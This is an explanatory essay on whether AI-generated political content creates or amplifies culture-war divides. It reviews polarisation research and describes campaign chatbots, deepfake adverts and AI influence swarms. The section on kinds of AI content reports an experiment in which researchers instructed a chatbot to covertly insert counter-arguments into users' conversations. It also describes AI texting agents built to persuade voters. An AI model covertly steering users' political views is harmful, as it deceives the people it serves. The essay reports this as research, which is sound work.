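# Does AI-generated political content create culture-war divides or amplify existing ones?

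## What the question means: culture wars, kinds of polarisation and AI political content

A culture war is a lasting political conflict over values, morality and ways of life rather than money and services. In the United States its best-known subjects are abortion, immigration and gender, all of which are hot-button issues, meaning single issues that provoke strong moral feeling. Since the 1990s scholars have disagreed about where such conflicts come from. Some think elites (politicians, party officials, campaign groups, media owners and prominent commentators) produce them for their own ends, while others think they grow out of real differences in ordinary citizens' beliefs. Artificial intelligence has given the dispute a new form because software can now produce text, audio and video meant to persuade people on any of these issues, in almost any quantity.

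The answer affects what could be done about these divides. Cutting off the supply of AI content would remove divides that it created, but divides that people already held have other causes, and would at best shrink to their earlier size. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that twenty-six American states passed laws on deceptive or harmful AI content in elections between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all of those laws address deception rather than division, though a truthful, openly labelled message can also set people against one another.

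### Where the term comes from

"Culture war" translates the German *Kulturkampf*, the struggle from 1871 to 1878 between Otto von Bismarck's Prussian government and the Catholic Church over schooling and church appointments. The modern American sense dates from 1991, when the sociologist James Davison Hunter published *Culture Wars: The Struggle to Define America*. The book traced disputes over abortion, school prayer and gay rights to two opposed moral outlooks.

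A year later the commentator Pat Buchanan, who had just lost the Republican presidential primaries to George H. W. Bush, took the idea to a national audience. In *Culture War Speech*, Buchanan (1992) told the party's convention that the election was "about more than who gets what" and described a war "for the soul of America". The speech covered abortion, prayer in schools, women in combat, pornography and the legal standing of gay couples. Buchanan put Bill and Hillary Clinton on one side of the war and Bush on the other, and called on his own followers to stand beside Bush.

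Critics have argued ever since that conflicts of this kind are artificial, because most citizens hold mixed and fairly moderate views and the people who declare the war gain from it. In his speech, Buchanan may have been describing a conflict that three million primary voters already felt, or teaching them which opinions belonged together and which party to blame. The same uncertainty applies to a persuasive AI-written message, which may express an existing divide or help create one.

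### Kinds of polarisation

People who argue about whether a country is polarised are often measuring different things. *Position polarisation* means people's views on an issue move towards opposite extremes. *Sorting* means views line up with party membership, which can happen without anyone's views becoming more extreme. Both widen the *partisan gap*, the difference between the average positions of two parties' supporters.

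Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, explain how easily partisan sorting is confused with position polarisation. Suppose nobody's opinions change, but voters become better at working out which party is closer to their views. Conservative Democrats become Republicans and liberal Republicans become Democrats. The partisan gap grows, so a researcher who relied on it would report a rise in position polarisation that never happened.

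To get round this problem, they ignored party labels. They used an algorithm to split respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, into the two groups with the most similar answers within each group to 14 policy questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the groups' positions rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, with almost all of the rise between 2008 and 2020. The groups also came to match the parties more closely, so Americans had sorted as well as drawn apart. The groups moved in opposite directions on seven of the questions, while on the other seven they moved the same way, mostly to the left, but at different speeds. The University of Cambridge, where most of the team works, calculates that the American left was 31.5% more socially liberal in 2024 than in 1988, and the right only 2.8% more conservative.

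*Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012), in *Affect, Not Ideology*, proposed it as an alternative definition of polarisation. At the time, "maximalists" argued that partisans' views had become more extreme, while "minimalists" saw little change beyond sorting. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, suggested that both camps could be right, because people's political identities can increase partisan bias and anger without an equal increase in disagreement over issues.

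*Perceived polarisation* is how far apart people believe the two sides are, and they usually overestimate the distance. Some surveys measure polarisation by asking citizens whether their country is divided, but Young and colleagues object that the answers may reveal little about actual disagreement.

Lelkes (2016), in *Mass Polarization*, put these measures side by side for the United States, using surveys that ran from 1972 to 2012, and found a different trend for each:

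- The public as a whole had not split towards the extremes, and many people still held a mix of moderate positions.
- Democrats and Republicans had less in common than before, because each party's supporters had become more consistent in their views.
- People perceived more polarisation than they used to, and their perceptions had, if anything, become more accurate.
- Partisans rated the other party much more coldly, while their ratings of their own party had not changed.

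The first of these findings seems to conflict with the rise that Young and colleagues measured, partly because Lelkes's data stop only four years into that rise.

*Salience*, finally, is how important people consider an issue when they judge parties or vote. It can rise even when nobody's opinion changes. Two neighbours who have always disagreed about abortion, but always voted on taxes, may begin to vote on abortion after a court ruling or a month of advertising. An issue has low salience when people will give an opinion on it if asked, but it hardly enters politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, picked universal basic income for their experiment because elected officials have paid it little attention and few Americans are likely to have a settled view on it.

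Saying that AI "polarises" people therefore means little without naming the measure. An attack advert could increase only people's hatred of the other side, while a patient chatbot could change only their positions on issues.

### Amplify, activate, manufacture

Political content *amplifies* a division when it enlarges an existing one or makes it more prominent. It *manufactures* a division when that division would not have existed without the content. The usual either-or question leaves out a case between these, in which content *activates* a division by turning a real difference that was not politically contested into a political conflict.

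Something close to activation has happened in the United States. UC3Nomics' *Understanding Social Divisions in the United States*, which summarises research on the period from 1981 to 2017, describes divisions over core values that ran much deeper than those of race, gender or income, and that the parties came to reflect more closely over time. According to the summary, American society could also have divided in another way in the 1980s and early 1990s. If so, the differences were real, but politics helped determine which of them became the conflict.

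An invented example shows why the three are hard to tell apart. In a town of 100 voters, 50 support Party A and 50 support Party B. The issue is whether the town's schools should replace separate boys' and girls' uniforms with a single uniform. The partisan gap is the share of A's supporters who favour the change minus the share of B's.

| Route | Before | What happens | After |
|---|---|---|---|
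| Amplify | 30 of A's supporters and 20 of B's are in favour; the gap is 20 points | 10 opponents in Party A come round to the idea, and 10 supporters of it in Party B turn against it | 40 of A's supporters and 10 of B's are in favour; the gap is 60 points |
| Activate | 25 of A's supporters and 25 of B's are in favour, the rest are against, and nobody votes on it; the gap is 0 | The parties take opposite sides. No one changes their mind, but 15 opponents leave A for B and 15 people in favour leave B for A | 40 and 10; 60 points |
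| Manufacture | Nobody has a view; the gap is 0 | Messages announce that A is for the change and B against it. In each party 40 voters adopt their party's line and 10 the opposite | 40 and 10; 60 points |

A pollster who arrives afterwards finds the same town every time: 80% of one party in favour and 20% of the other. Nothing in the answers gives away the route. (The manufactured case runs on a *party cue*, a signal of which party supports a position, which voters use as a shortcut for forming a view.)

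An earlier poll would help only if it had included the right questions. On the first two routes, the town splits 50 to 50 both before and after, so a pollster who recorded opinions but not party would see no change. On the last two routes, a pollster who recorded only the partisan gap would see it go from 0 to 60, but could not tell people who had quietly disagreed for years from people who had never thought about uniforms. No number of polls would show that AI content, rather than the parties' own speeches, had caused the change.

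The three routes differ in what the town would have looked like without the content. If the content amplified a divide, the town would still have had a gap of 20 points. If it activated one, 50 people would still have disagreed with 50 others, but they would not have voted on it. If it manufactured one, there would have been nothing to argue about.

Young and colleagues found that their two groups of Americans held much the same views on abortion in 1988 but were far apart by 2024. Americans already disagreed about abortion in 1988, but not along the general line between left and right. Since only the division between the camps was new, the change is closer to activation than to manufacture.

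### What counts as AI political content

Most of the text in question comes from a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write and converse, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In training, the model learns to predict the next word and then to follow instructions. When asked for a letter urging churchgoing parents to oppose a school policy, it produces one within seconds, word by word, using patterns from the arguments it has processed. Training is very expensive, but the developer pays for it once, and each further message needs only a little computing time.

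AI can produce political text cheaply, but reaching an audience still costs money. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid about five cents in computing for each persuasive conversation. Recruiting people cost far more: they spent $199.74 on social media adverts inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations, or about $3.63 each. Across several ways of recruiting people, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, against $100 with conventional video advertising. This comparison favours the chatbot, because they assumed that its full effect in surveys would carry over to real life, but that only 1% of the video advert's survey effect would.

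The simplest form of AI political content is written campaign material. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran detection software over the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates for American office from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI text and images rose significantly, challengers used more of them than incumbents, and campaigns often did not disclose this. Detectors make mistakes, so the levels are estimates. Much of this material is routine copy, which gets less attention than deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of a person's face or voice.

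Campaigns also use AI to hold text conversations with voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a human nearly always writes the opening message and the AI takes over when someone replies. About 5–10% of recipients respond, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, so about 0.5–2% of all recipients have an exchange that long. The campaign gives the system approved material, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some agents mainly collect voters' concerns, while others try to persuade. Wisconsin Public Radio reported on a "virtual assistant" that texted undecided voters during a state Supreme Court race and offered to answer questions, with the aim of helping the liberal candidate.

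Conversations with general-purpose chatbots are different because the user chooses the subject. In the three collections of conversations that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines, politics is a recurring minority of use, though political conversations run longer than the rest. Velez and colleagues tested how a company could exploit such conversations by instructing a chatbot to slip in arguments against each user's view of basic income whenever the conversation allowed it. After five weeks, only a third of those users had encountered the topic. The researchers then added prompts about economics to the home page, but after eight weeks 40% still had not encountered it. Abortion and immigration came up less often than jobs and the economy, so a chatbot that tried the same thing on a culture-war issue would have fewer chances.

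Synthetic images and video attract the most attention, and by 11 October 2026 sponsors had spent $137 million on AI-generated adverts for that year's American elections. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes one from the Texas Republican Ken Paxton's Senate campaign, which shows the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon and declaring that God is non-binary. The scene is fabricated, but the quarrel over religion and gender that it draws on is much older than the advert. Whether an image is fake is therefore a separate question from whether the divide it draws on was manufactured. Some AI-generated political content is not about culture at all, such as another Republican advert in which a Tooth Fairy can no longer afford to pay children in New York.

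Automated accounts are another category. An *inauthentic network* is a group of accounts that act together and hide who controls them. Such networks existed long before LLMs. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of a more capable version, in which co-operating AI agents imitate how people behave in groups. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the word "swarm" only for agents that maintain their identities, adapt to the responses they get and pursue a goal with some independence. By that definition, a person who uses an LLM to write for fifty false accounts is running an ordinary influence campaign, but producing the text faster. According to the same paper, no one has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

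The last form, posts that ordinary people write or illustrate with AI help, is the hardest to count. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had generated roughly 12% of the images in general users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses some 38 million comments from Reddit's largest communities, including r/politics, to estimate how much of the text is machine-generated. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scores Reddit comments for how human they look and classes the bottom 30% as AI-assisted. That cut-off allows comparisons between more and less machine-like writing, but it cannot show how common AI-assisted comments are because it fixes their share in advance. Someone who asks a model to sharpen a comment on abortion probably held the opinion already, so amplification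 is the natural first guess, unless the model's wording leads the writer or readers to views they would not otherwise have held.

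## The case that culture wars are made from above

Scholars who trace culture wars to elites start from the observation that ordinary Americans' opinions are much less divided than American politics. In *Culture War? The Myth of a Polarized America* (2004), the political scientist Morris Fiorina, with Samuel Abrams and Jeremy Pope, argued that most citizens held moderate views while politicians offered them polarised choices. On this account, elites can pick a disagreement that citizens already have instead of inventing one, then attach it to the parties and keep talking about it until people vote on it.

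### Moderate citizens, polarised choices

Fiorina's argument depends on a distinction between positions and choices. A position is what a voter thinks, while a choice also depends on which candidates are running. For example, a voter might want to allow abortion early in pregnancy and restrict it later. If both candidates accept some restrictions, this voter may decide based on taxes or character. If one candidate would ban nearly all abortions and the other would permit nearly all of them, the same voter has to take a side, and will appear to be on one side of a moral conflict even though their opinions haven't changed.

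In an essay for the Hoover Institution before the 2004 presidential election, Fiorina gave an example of voters choosing moderates when they had the option. The six Democratic-leaning states where George W. Bush had done worst in 2000 all elected Republican governors in 2002.

Fiorina (2024), in *Once More Unto the Breach*, still held to the argument twenty years later. Since 1972 the General Social Survey, a national poll, has included questions on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in each of six circumstances. The average American says yes to about four. The answers barely moved for more than four decades, until support for elective abortion rose between 2016 and 2022. The makeup of the parties changed far more. Until the early 1990s the average Democrat and the average Republican differed little on abortion. The Democrats had as many conservatives as liberals in 1980,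 but liberals now outnumber conservatives in the party by five to one.

This sorting started earlier and went further among donors and campaign workers than among less involved citizens. We would expect this pattern if positions spread from elites to the public, but it could also arise because attentive people are the first to notice which party suits them.

Young and colleagues ignored party labels and still found two camps moving apart after 2008, which seems to contradict Fiorina. Fiorina argues that an index combining many questions can show a wider split even when nobody's view on any single question is more extreme. This happens if, for example, people who support abortion rights become more likely to be liberal on race and the economy as well. It is unclear how much of the recent widening this explains.

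Fiorina told Alex Kliment, in *Q+A*, that polarisation is mainly found in a "political class" of roughly 15% of the country, the people who give money, work on campaigns and post about politics. He also said that in 1960 he would have expected the Democrats to become the party opposed to abortion, because they had the support of Catholics and Southern Baptists. If the parties could have taken each other's positions, voters' moral values alone cannot have decided which side each party took. Other researchers have tested this idea with online "parallel worlds".

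The sociologist Alan Wolfe came to a similar view after his team interviewed 200 middle-class suburbanites at length around Boston, Atlanta, Tulsa and San Diego for *One Nation, After All* (1998). Wolfe found that the same people held both of the moral outlooks that Hunter had attributed to opposing camps. They valued faith and traditional families, yet were reluctant to tell anyone else how to live. The main exception was homosexuality, which many condemned outright. Middle-class suburbs are a favourable place to look for moderation, so the interviews are better evidence about the country's large middle than about its committed minorities.

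### How citizens take up their side's position

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes how divisions among elites could reach a moderate and inattentive public. Politicians and commentators make arguments and signal who is on which side. People who follow politics closely receive more of these messages, accepting those from sources they trust and resisting those from the other camp. Less attentive people often miss the signals and accept whatever arguments reach them. When pollsters ask a question, people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, mostly ones they have heard recently, rather than from a stored opinion.

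The theory predicts that the most attentive liberals and conservatives will agree when elites agree, and will split the most when elites split. A simple story of deep-rooted values does not predict this. Zaller found this pattern in opinion on the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties backed the war, attentive liberals and conservatives supported it more than inattentive ones did. After liberal politicians turned against it, attentive liberals did too, and moved away from attentive conservatives.

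Ordinary polls cannot show whether voters choose candidates who share their views or adopt the views of candidates they already support. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz tried to separate the two using panel surveys, which question the same people several times. He compared people's answers before and after an issue became prominent in a campaign. If voters choose candidates based on the issue, their early opinions should predict who switches candidate, whereas if they adopt their candidate's views, their early vote preferences should predict who changes their mind.

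One of Lenz's cases was the 2000 presidential election, in which Bush proposed letting workers invest part of the payroll taxes they paid toward Social Security, the public pension. Voters who learned the candidates' positions tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred, and Lenz found little sign that people switched candidates over the issue. Fiorina cites studies of the 2016 election in which some voters likewise chose a candidate and then adopted that candidate's economic and cultural positions.

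Few people, however, have strong feelings about pension investment. Abortion may be different, and Fiorina himself mentions research in which people changed party to match their view on abortion. Lenz's evidence therefore supports the top-down account best for issues that are new, technical or remote from daily life, and less well for the oldest culture-war issues.

### Why take an extreme stand?

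Edward Glaeser, Giacomo Ponzetto and Jesse Shapiro explained in *Strategic Extremism* (2005) how candidates can gain by moving away from the centre. A candidate who does this loses voters in the middle and wins no new ones further out, because those people already had no better option. But supporters also decide whether to vote and whether to give money, and a position they feel strongly about makes them more likely to do both.

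A stand that rouses a candidate's supporters would rouse the opponent's supporters just as much, so the candidate gains only if supporters are more likely than opponents to hear it. Suppose an uncompromising promise on abortion would bring out 100 extra supporters and 100 extra opponents, and lose 20 moderates to the other side, if everyone heard it. The extra turnout would cancel out, and the lost moderates would make the promise a mistake. If the promise instead reaches all the supporters but only a third of the opponents and moderates, the rival gains about 33 votes from turnout and 7 from defections, and the promise is well worth making.

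Glaeser and colleagues treated churches as one place where politicians can address supporters without opponents hearing. This works poorly when hardly anyone attends, because there are few supporters to reach, or when nearly everyone does, because opponents hear the message too. Religious issues should therefore divide the parties most where about half the population goes to church regularly. Across countries and American states, they found that religion did divide voters most where attendance was moderate. A private text conversation between a campaign's AI agent and a voter would keep a message from opponents at least as well as a sermon does.

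*Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers another explanation for cultural campaigning. In its model, voters try to work out what kind of politician each candidate is, and cultural statements are easier to interpret than economic ones. Politicians therefore send more signals about culture even if voters care more about the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why politicians keep campaigning on culture*, candidates in the model also become more extreme on culture to set themselves apart, while their economic messages converge. The same article notes that the share of voters who called the economy "extremely important" rose from 36% in 1996 to 52% in 2024, so cultural politics grew while voters' concern about the economy also grew.

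Campaign groups depend on members and donations, which gives them a reason to keep a conflict going. In *Gun Crusaders* (2009), the sociologist Scott Melzer argued that the National Rifle Association turned gun ownership into a culture-war cause. It began as a shooting association but came to present gun control as part of a wider assault on freedom, self-reliance and traditional manhood. Susan Ridgely's work on Focus on the Family, the Christian organisation that the psychologist James Dobson founded in 1977, describes how people who came for parenting advice also got political news from a source they trusted. In both accounts, the organisation gave existing worries a political meaning. But we can't infer from them how American politics would look without these groups, because the people who joined or tuned in were already more receptive than most.

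### The business of the culture war

Most top-down accounts say that culture wars start with politicians or activists. In *The Business of the Culture War*, the economists Noy and Rao (2026) argue that the media come first, and they provide the most detailed evidence for a top-down account. They collected televised campaign adverts from 1960 to 2022 and national television news from 1968 to 2022. The news came from the old broadcast networks (ABC, CBS and NBC) and cable channels such as Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. They sorted the adverts and news into 88 topics, and classed each topic as economic, cultural or other.

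The paper found that politicians talk mostly about the economy, while cable news talks mostly about culture. Levine quotes several of its figures in *The Democratic Party and the media environment*. In the 2016 election cycle, the economy took up about three-quarters of political advertising but only a quarter of cable coverage. Since 2000, candidates' adverts have been almost ten times as likely as cable news to discuss corporate taxes, while cable news has been almost ten times as likely as candidates to discuss LGBTQ issues. By 2022, 70% of cable coverage was cultural. *The diminishing state of shared reality on US television news* (2023) measured airtime on 24 topics and also found that cable networks gave a large share to hot-button issues.

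Noy and Rao explain the difference by what channels and candidates are trying to maximise. Both can gain a person by *poaching* from a rival or by *mobilising* someone who would otherwise have watched a sitcom or not voted. Advertisers pay for audience size, so a channel gains equally from either. An election depends on the margin, so a candidate gains twice as much from poaching a voter as from mobilising one, because the opponent also loses a vote.

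Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economic message takes six people from a rival and mobilises two, while a cultural message takes two and mobilises eight. A TV channel gains eight viewers from the economic message and ten from the cultural one, so it chooses culture. A candidate chooses economics, because each voter taken from a rival improves the margin by two, so the economic message is worth 14 votes and the cultural one 12.

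To find out whether real audiences behave like this, Noy and Rao used second-by-second household viewing data from smart televisions. They compared how long people stayed after tuning in to an economic segment and to a cultural one. Since some shows and evenings hold viewers better than others, they controlled for the programme, time slot, day of the week, month and date. In effect, they asked whether people who tuned in to a cultural segment on Sean Hannity's Fox show at 8 p.m. on a particular Thursday stayed longer than expected for that show and that evening.

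When a network goes from an entirely cultural segment to an entirely economic one, its audience falls by an average of 2.2%, according to *A very simple explanation for why politics is broken*, an article on the study. That is about a sixth of the loss from a commercial break. Where those viewers went matters more for the theory. Economic segments lost more viewers to entertainment or the off switch than cultural segments did, and fewer to rival news channels. Cultural coverage was therefore better at drawing people who would otherwise not watch news, while economic coverage was better at drawing viewers from rival channels. The effect is small for a single segment, but an all-day news channel chooses between the two many times.

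The same reasoning explains the difference between cable and broadcast news. Broadcasters air one or two hours of news a day, while a cable news channel spends most of its day competing with entertainment. Noy and Rao found that cable's advantage from cultural coverage was greatest when broadcast news was least available. Consistent with this, the people who began watching Fox News and MSNBC after 1996 came mainly from demographic groups that had watched a lot of entertainment rather than a lot of news.

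Noy and Rao estimate that 40% of the gap in content between news outlets and politicians would close if outlets pursued vote share as politicians do, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The business of the culture war* (2025). The evidence on politicians is weaker. Nobody has second-by-second data on voters, and Noy and Rao describe as only "suggestive" their finding that candidates with more economic adverts do better at the polls. Campaigns also use cultural questions to poach voters, raising them as wedge issues to split an opponent's supporters.

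### Channel numbers as a natural experiment

If cable news covers culture because viewers already care about it, a correlation between watching and caring would prove little. Noy and Rao needed something that made people watch more cable news for reasons unrelated to their politics. They used channel numbers, a method from Martin and Yurukoglu (2017). The same channel has different numbers in different places, and people flicking through channels are more likely to land on a low number than a high one. A town where Fox News is channel 30 will therefore watch a little more of it than a similar town where it is channel 60. To check that the numbers did not simply follow local taste, Martin and Yurukoglu looked at satellite subscribers in the same areas, whose channel numbers do not depend on the local cable company. Those subscribers watched no more Fox News where its cable number was low.

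Noy and Rao estimated how much channel numbers shifted cable news viewing in each county. They then related only that part of viewing to the content of candidates' adverts and to answers to Gallup's long-running question about the most important problem facing the country. Where channel numbers led people to watch more cable news, voters named more cultural problems relative to economic ones, and politicians' adverts also shifted toward cultural issues.

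Noy and Rao used these estimates to calculate what would have happened between 2000 and 2022 without Fox News and MSNBC. The table shows cultural mentions minus economic ones, in percentage points, so a negative figure means economic mentions were more common.

| | Voters' most important problem | Candidates' adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −29 | −65 |
| 2022 | −20 | −13 |
| 2022 without either channel | −29 | −62 |
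| Share of the change due to Fox News alone | 90% | 68% |
| Share due to MSNBC alone | 30% | 59% |
| Share due to both | 106% | 93% |

On these figures, the two channels account for practically the whole shift. Yet in December 2025 Rao told Grossmann (2025), in *How media incentives stoked the culture war*, that cable news explained "around a third" of the increase since 1996, among both voters and politicians. He also named social media, the attacks of September 11 and the financial crisis as influences. The two sets of numbers start from different years and are hard to reconcile. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Noy and Rao call the later calculation "back-of-the-envelope". It extrapolates from the effect of small differences in viewing to a world with no Fox News or MSNBC, and the total change among voters was only nine points, so a modest error in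 the estimate would change the percentage a lot.

Fiorina gave another reason for caution about cable's influence when he told Stanford News (2017) that only about 1% of the electorate watched Fox News or the MSNBC presenter Rachel Maddow in the evening. More people watch at some point in a year than on a given night, and candidates can carry cable's themes to people who never watch, but a very large national effect seems unlikely with so small an audience.

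The order of events also matters to Noy and Rao's case. Politicians gain most from poaching, so they should stay close to the existing dividing line and move only after voters have. Organisations that want the largest possible following, including channels, pundits and interest groups, should move first. Noy told Grossmann that politicians began talking more about culture around 2012, long after cable news did, and that the broadcast networks had been moving the same way under pressure to make a profit. He was less sure when the wider conflict began, since different measures give different dates. He thinks televangelism and talk radio, which were also growing in the 1980s and 1990s, probably contributed.

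Both of Noy and Rao's outcomes measure salience, which can rise while opinions stay the same. The results show that media can determine which disagreements politics is about, but not that cable news created those disagreements. Making a disagreement more salient would count as activation if it had played no part in politics before, and as amplification if it had.

Cable programmes also seem unlikely to challenge anyone's opinion. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) ranks topics by how often hosts and guests disagreed on them. Abortion, immigration, gun violence and policing were among the topics with the least disagreement on most channels, while the economy and election campaigns produced some of the most. Viewers mostly hear what their own side thinks, which is the kind of signal Zaller's theory requires.

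### Whether one party's elites do more of it

Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins argued in *Asymmetric Politics* (2016) that the Republican Party is the vehicle of an ideological movement, while the Democratic Party is a coalition of social groups that each want particular things from government. Americans tend to favour conservative principles in general but liberal positions on specific policies. Republicans therefore do better when politics is about broad values and national identity, and Democrats when it is about specific programmes. Conservatives also built their own media, which told their audience to distrust other outlets. If culture wars come from above, Republican elites would have more reason than Democratic elites to wage them, and better means of doing so.

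Evidence from television partly supports this case. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) scored 408,464 news episodes from 2013 to 2025 for partisanship. Fox News and MSNBC were both heavily one-sided on culture-war issues, Fox more so, while the broadcast networks stayed close to neutral. Noy and Rao found larger effects for Fox News too, which Rao puts down partly to its larger audience. They had expected the two channels to cover different issues and were surprised at how similar the mix was. For example, Fox spends a great deal of time denying racial bias in policing, and MSNBC does the same mocking Fox's interest in the "war on Christmas".

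Noy would not say which side had done more to make cultural issues prominent. Republican politicians increased their cultural advertising somewhat more than Democrats did, but he pointed out that left-wing professionals also promote cultural ideas at work and online, which a study of adverts and television does not cover. The Cambridge researchers found that the American left's social views moved most after 1988, so the side that broadcasts the conflict more is not necessarily the side whose opinions change more.

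### Can elites sell only what audiences want?

Critics of the top-down view can accept nearly all of this evidence and still conclude that elites are responding to public demand. On their account, channels cover culture because viewers stay for it, and viewers stay because they care. Noy agreed, when Grossmann asked him, that cable networks were responding to "some latent demand". Rao said much the same of Fox News, which entered a market full of conservatives who already distrusted the mainstream press.

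Towns with the same tastes but different channel numbers for Fox News differed in how concerned they were about culture. This answers part of the objection, because it shows that supply has an effect of its own. Martin and Yurukoglu also estimated that Fox News's political slant was further to the right than the one that would have won it the most viewers. A channel that only gave its audience what it wanted would have been more moderate. Among people whom a low channel number had led to watch, they estimated that an additional two and a half minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points.

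Even so, viewers' existing preferences are part of how news polarises them. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, people prefer channels that already lean their way and then drift further in that direction. Noy and Rao likewise assume that a segment on gender or immigration will keep some viewers who would stop watching during one on tax, and they suggest that this is because cultural issues touch on deeper and less negotiable preferences. Grossmann objected that cultural politics has grown in many democracies with different media and party systems, which makes American cable news a less likely cause. Rao replied that the conflict began earlier and covers more issues in the United States, and that social media later spread it elsewhere. That may be right, but the channel-number experiment covered only the United States, and it varied how much cultural conflict Americans saw on television without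 varying whether they had underlying disagreements.

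## The case that culture wars rest on real differences in values

James Davison Hunter, who gave the culture war its modern name, thought Americans' disagreements stemmed from different ideas of what makes anything right or wrong. Later researchers have tested the narrower claim that ordinary citizens hold their opinions on issues such as abortion firmly enough to switch parties over them.

### Two sources of moral authority

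In *The Enduring Culture War*, Hunter (2006) traced the theory to a puzzle from the late 1980s. Americans were fighting over abortion, textbooks, arts funding and gay rights in unconnected places, yet the sides lined up in similar ways. Class, education, age and occupation explained little about who took which side. Conservative Protestants, Catholics and Jews were forming alliances despite a long history of hostility, often against liberal members of their own faiths.

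Hunter answered that the allies agreed about where moral authority comes from. People with an *orthodox* outlook place it outside the individual, in God, nature or tradition, so they regard moral standards as more or less fixed. The literary quarterly VQR quotes Hunter's 1991 phrase for this, "an external, definable, and transcendent authority". People with a *progressive* outlook base morality on human experience and expect it to change with circumstances. Many are religious but reinterpret their faith to fit modern life. Hunter profiled people on both sides of the abortion debate who acted on their theology. The Episcopalian Bea Blair worked for an abortion-rights group, and the Orthodox rabbi Yehuda Levin committed civil disobedience at abortion clinics.

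According to this theory, people who argue about abortion are also arguing about motherhood, personal liberty and what we owe one another. Their deeper disagreement is about who or what has the authority to settle the question. Politicians who want different tax rates can agree on one in between, but there is no obvious compromise between obeying a divine command and revising it.

Hunter thought most Americans were in the middle, between the two camps. Individuals held these outlooks in countless variations, which were lost when institutions and their leaders turned them into public argument. In the 1991 book he called public discourse "largely a language of elites" and said this was why the majority went unheard. He and Fiorina therefore agree about a good deal. They differ mainly over whether elites are expressing a conflict that already exists in the culture or imposing one on people who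 don't share it.

When critics cited surveys that found many moderate citizens, Hunter replied that a culture includes institutions, symbols and people with unusual influence as well as individual opinions. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, since no survey of moderate citizens could count against it. Another objection is that religion may not be the real dividing line. Religion Unplugged's *Why Ideology, Not Faith, Drives The Culture War* compares the two explanations using questions on abortion and other issues from a 2023–24 Pew survey, and favours ideology.

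### Which came first, the issue or the party?

Most theories of public opinion assume that people take their views on abortion and gay rights from their religion and their party. In *Moral Power*, Goren and Chapp (2017) tested whether those views also shape people's religion and party. They used four panel studies from between 1992 and 2012, in which interviewers questioned the same Americans again four or six years later. They combined each person's answers on abortion and gay rights into a scale from 0 (most progressive) to 1 (most orthodox), and measured party identification from 0 (strong Democrat) to 1 (strong Republican). They also measured religious commitment and whether people took the Bible literally.

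As in Lenz's study, the test was whether people's early answers on one subject predicted later changes in the other. If opinions influence party loyalty, for example, Democrats who opposed abortion in 1992 should have drifted towards the Republicans by 1996 more than equally loyal Democrats who did not. Goren and Chapp made the comparison in both directions. Their results for 1992 to 1996 were:

- Party in 1996 = 0.78 × party in 1992 + 0.22 × issue views in 1992 + other factors
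- Issue views in 1996 = 0.67 × issue views in 1992 + 0.06 × party in 1992 + other factors

The other factors were religion, age, sex, race and whether the person had a degree. The 0.22 means that we would expect two people who were alike in 1992, except for being at opposite ends of the issue scale, to be 22% of the party scale apart by 1996. That is about 1.3 steps on the usual seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. The typical effect is smaller because most people are not at the extremes.

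The study's *Online Appendices* give these estimates for all four panels, along with a second set that corrects for errors in people's survey answers:

| Panel | Effect of issue views on later party | Effect of party on later issue views | Issue views on party, corrected | Party on issue views, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–96 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.01* |
| 2006–10 | 0.11 | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.04 |
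| 2008–12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02* |
| 2006–12 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In the main estimates, issue views predicted later party better than party predicted later issue views in every panel. In the 1990s this was mostly due to views on gay rights rather than abortion, while in 2006–10 views on abortion mattered slightly more. People with orthodox views on abortion and gay rights also tended to become more literal about the Bible and, in most panels, more religiously committed. Religious commitment had a somewhat larger effect on issue views than issue views had on religious commitment. Hunter's theory that beliefs about moral authority come first explains only part of this.

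Goren and Chapp also tested whether a candidate influences voters' views on abortion and gay rights. How warmly people felt towards Bill Clinton in 1992 did not detectably predict their views on these issues in 1996, although voting for him predicted a small move to the left. Their 1992 views on the issues did predict how they felt about him later. Among people who had rated him equally in 1992, those with the most orthodox views rated him about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale in 1996 than those with the most progressive views. Lenz had found that a candidate's influence was strong on pension investment, so voters seem to treat abortion and gay rights differently.

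### What the repeated interviews cannot settle

This method cannot rule out that something the researchers did not measure changed both opinions. Someone who joins a conservative church might turn against abortion within a year and start voting Republican three years later. The church would have caused both changes, even though their opinion on abortion changed first.

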